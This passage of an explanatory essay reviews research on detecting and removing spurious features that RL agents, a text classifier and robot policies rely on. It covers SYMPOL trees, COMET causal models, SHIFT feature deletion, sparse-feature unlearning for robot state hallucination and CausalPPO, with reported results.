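A tree that imitates a network may behave differently from it, so reading the tree may not reveal what the network does. Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, avoid this problem by training the tree directly. Their method, SYMPOL, uses trees that compare one feature with a threshold at each branch. Ordinary neural-network training cannot adjust these thresholds, because a tiny change usually leaves the decision the same, so the gradient is zero. SYMPOL makes a yes-or-no decision at each branch when it runs the tree, but calculates the gradient as if the decision were a smooth sigmoid. The critic is an ordinary neural network.

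The finished trees had about 50 nodes on average, few enough for a person to inspect. One came from DistShift, a small grid world where the agent has to reach a goal without touching lava. During training, the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved. The agent solved the task, but its tree contained essentially two rules: keep an empty square on the left, which made the agent follow the wall, and do not step into lava.

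When Marton's team moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck, as expected from the tree. They report that less readable policies failed in the same way. They then retrained the tree on levels with random positions. The new tree had rules for avoiding lava and walls and for finding the goal, and it solved the altered levels shown in the paper. They show the improvement in pictures but give no success rates.

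Retraining on random positions is a weaker test of the diagnosis than deleting one feature. It breaks the links between several features and reward at once, so it would probably help whether the agent had relied on the wall, the corner or the position of the lava. The evidence that this agent followed the wall comes from its tree.

Readable trees can reduce performance, depending on the task. Higher scores are better in every row.

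| Task | SYMPOL tree | Tree that imitates a network | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landing a spacecraft | −57 | −150 | 241 |
| Balancing a pendulum | −323 | −854 | −191 |
| Crossing a gap in lava, larger grid | 0.953 | 0.799 | 0.760 |
| DistShift | 0.939 | 0.954 | 0.951 |

SYMPOL matched or beat the network in the grid worlds but did much worse at landing a spacecraft, where the agent has to control continuous physical motion. Marton (2026) adds in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* that tree-based models also do poorly on images and text. A CoinRun agent that sees pixels would therefore need something else to identify the objects first.

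### Modelling what causes what

A list of objects does not break the correlation in Pong between the movements of the ball and the opponent, so Dillies and colleagues propose giving agents a causal world model, a set of equations for what makes each object move. An agent that planned with a correct model could work out that the ball's path does not depend on the opponent following it.

The tool COMET builds the model from a game's internal memory. It searches for short equations that link what appears on screen to values in memory, such as "ball height = value A − 14". It then looks for the rule that updates each value, such as "new A = A + B", and repeats the search for B and any other new value. Finally, a language model labels the values, for example naming B the ball's vertical speed.

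COMET recovered much of Pong and Freeway correctly from about 8,000 steps of play in each, but it made a mistake in Pong that resembles the agents' own. The opponent moves down when the ball is below it, but COMET concluded that the opponent's speed equals the ball's, which is simpler and nearly always true. The researchers suggest testing the model counterfactually by changing the ball's speed in memory to see whether the opponent's movement really depends on it.

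COMET has not yet been tested by training an agent with these models, so there are no scores from before and after correction. It also needs access to the environment's internal memory, which developers have for a simulator but not for the physical world.

### Deleting features inside an ordinary network

Most networks have no named concepts to delete, but a sparse autoencoder can supply candidates. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) uses these candidates in a method called SHIFT, which was tested on a text classifier, not an agent. The classifier, built on a small language model, learned to distinguish professors from nurses by their biographies. Every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse was a woman, so the labels did not indicate whether the classifier should use profession or gender.

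SHIFT has four steps:

1. Estimate how much setting each feature to zero would change the classifier's performance, and keep the features with large effects. Integrated gradients make this much faster than testing every feature separately.
2. Read examples of text that activate each remaining feature, and judge whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
4. If necessary, train the classifier further on the same data.

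The researchers judged 55 of the 67 features found in the first step to be irrelevant, including some that promoted language associated with women. They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

The paper reports how often the classifier's output matched the person's profession (P) and how often it matched their gender (G), which is enough to calculate its accuracy when the two conflict. The output matches both labels or neither for a male professor or a female nurse, and exactly one label for a female professor or a male nurse. Because the groups are the same size, accuracy on profession is P + G − 50% when gender and profession agree as in training, and P − G + 50% when they conflict.

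| Classifier | Agreeing cases | Conflict cases | Worst of the four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.3% | 24.5% | 24.4% |
| 55 features deleted | 92.5% | 84.5% | 76.0% |
| 55 features deleted, then retrained | 95.1% | 91.1% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 92.4% | 93.6% | 91.9% |

Deleting the features raised accuracy by 60 points in conflict cases and lowered it by about 7 in agreeing cases. The classifier trained on balanced data did no better in agreeing cases than the edited one, so the original classifier's 99.3% accuracy there probably relied partly on gender. The 7-point loss therefore doesn't show that the deletions damaged the classifier's ability to recognise a profession.

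Marks and colleagues also compared human judgement with a method that used the gender labels in the balanced data to find and delete the 55 features that contributed most to identifying gender. Both gave an overall accuracy of 88.5%, but accuracy in the worst group was 76.0% with human judgement and 62.9% with the label-based method. Deleting 55 neurons, also chosen using the balanced data, raised accuracy in the worst group to only 41.5%.

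These are strong results for a difficult kind of training data, but people could easily recognise the artefact. Robot policies may be harder to interpret, since Swann and colleagues could not match about a fifth of the features they inspected to a recognisable event or state. The autoencoders also left 1–15% of the variation in the language model's activity unexplained, and SHIFT has no named features to delete there.

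SHIFT deletes features after the network has learned to use them, while concept ablation fine-tuning (Casademunt et al., 2025) blocks chosen directions during training. A developer can block a direction with the same operation Hilton's team used to remove the buzzsaw detector. In the coin game, if the blocked direction were the network's only record of the wall, training could improve the score only by increasing the weight on the coin. But the network could still come to rely on the wall if it had a second record or learned to make one in another direction.

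### Suppressing features linked to robot failures

In *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) tried a similar approach with robots. They studied what they call state hallucination, in which a robot acts as though it has completed a step when it has not. For example, it closes its gripper on empty air, then moves to the destination and opens the gripper there.

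The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on the policies' activity and recorded each feature separately in different regions of the image, such as the gripper or the target object. They took the feature's peak activation in each run and averaged it over three kinds of run: failures with hallucination (H), failures without it (N) and successes without it (C). Their score for choosing which features to suppress simplifies to

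2.5H − 1.5C − N

A high score means the feature is much more active in hallucinated failures than in other runs. The researchers selected the five highest-scoring combinations of feature and region, along with five associated with success. Further training then weakened the first group in failed runs and strengthened the second in successful ones.

For comparison, they also tried gradient ascent, which trains the policy to become worse at predicting the actions from its hallucinated failures.

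| Policy and measure | Original | Gradient ascent | Selected features |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, runs with hallucination | 70.0% | 84.0% | 44.0% |
| OpenVLA, successful runs | 26.0% | 0.0% | 58.0% |
| π0.5, runs with hallucination | 40.0% | 60.0% | 22.9% |
| π0.5, successful runs | 41.9% | 4.8% | 54.3% |

Gradient ascent destroyed most of the policies' abilities, while changing selected features improved both measures. On average, 89% of previously good behaviour stayed good, counting both successful runs and steps without hallucination. In 50 runs on a physical robot arm, the share of runs that succeeded without hallucination rose by an average of 20 percentage points.

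Suppression appears to account for most of the improvement. When the researchers left out the training that strengthened features associated with success, average success in simulation was 55.2%, compared with 56.2% for the full method. Repeating the training with randomly chosen features would show how much of the improvement depended on which features were chosen.

However, the features may not be training artefacts. Lee and colleagues chose them because they were active in failed runs, and a feature can be active because the robot has already failed. To show that a feature is an artefact, researchers would need to check whether it correlated with success in the training demonstrations but not in the altered scenes. The method can be useful without this evidence, but its success does not show why the robots failed.

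### Blocking a known artefact, and what can replace it

A developer who already knows the artefact can withhold it from the policy. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces CausalPPO, an algorithm that ignores spurious features "by construction", and reports a "gap reduction" of 99.8–100%. Its benchmark for spurious features uses three versions of CartPole, a task in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart.

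If the policy never receives the spurious feature, changing that feature can't affect its choices, so one would expect near-perfect results. The method's weakness is that someone must already know which features to withhold, so it can only address dependences that have already been found. Minimax regret training doesn't require this knowledge.

Withholding a feature is also harder when the agent sees images. Da Costa Cunha and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that trains in sunny California and learns to associate a blue sky with safety. Hiding the sky would break that association, but it would also hide clouds that might warn of rain. Gajcin and Dusparic faced the same problem with their traffic agent, and retrained it instead of hiding the car in front. The penalty for needless tool calls can also change how an agent responds to a cue without hiding it.

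Even after a successful deletion, the agent may switch to another artefact. Suppose a flag always stands beside the wall in the coin game. If the developer hides the wall and retrains the agent, it could put a weight of 3 on the flag and keep its weight of 1 on the coin. Its accuracy would return to 0.982 in training, but would again be only 0.119 when the coin was on the opposite side from the flag. Testing the agent with the wall hidden or moved would not reveal the new dependence.

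Retraining in the SHIFT experiment could also have made the classifier rely on gender again, because gender still predicted every label. This test showed no such return. The classifier's output matched the person's gender 54.0% of the time before retraining and 52.0% afterwards, where 50% is chance. None of the agent experiments described here measured reliance on other features after a deletion. The guided Pong agent, for example, no longer needed to see its opponent, but this does not show that it relied only on the ball. To check whether an agent has come to rely on another unintended feature, researchers would have to repeat the search for artefacts on the corrected agent, using levels that separate the intended feature from everything that accompanied it in training.
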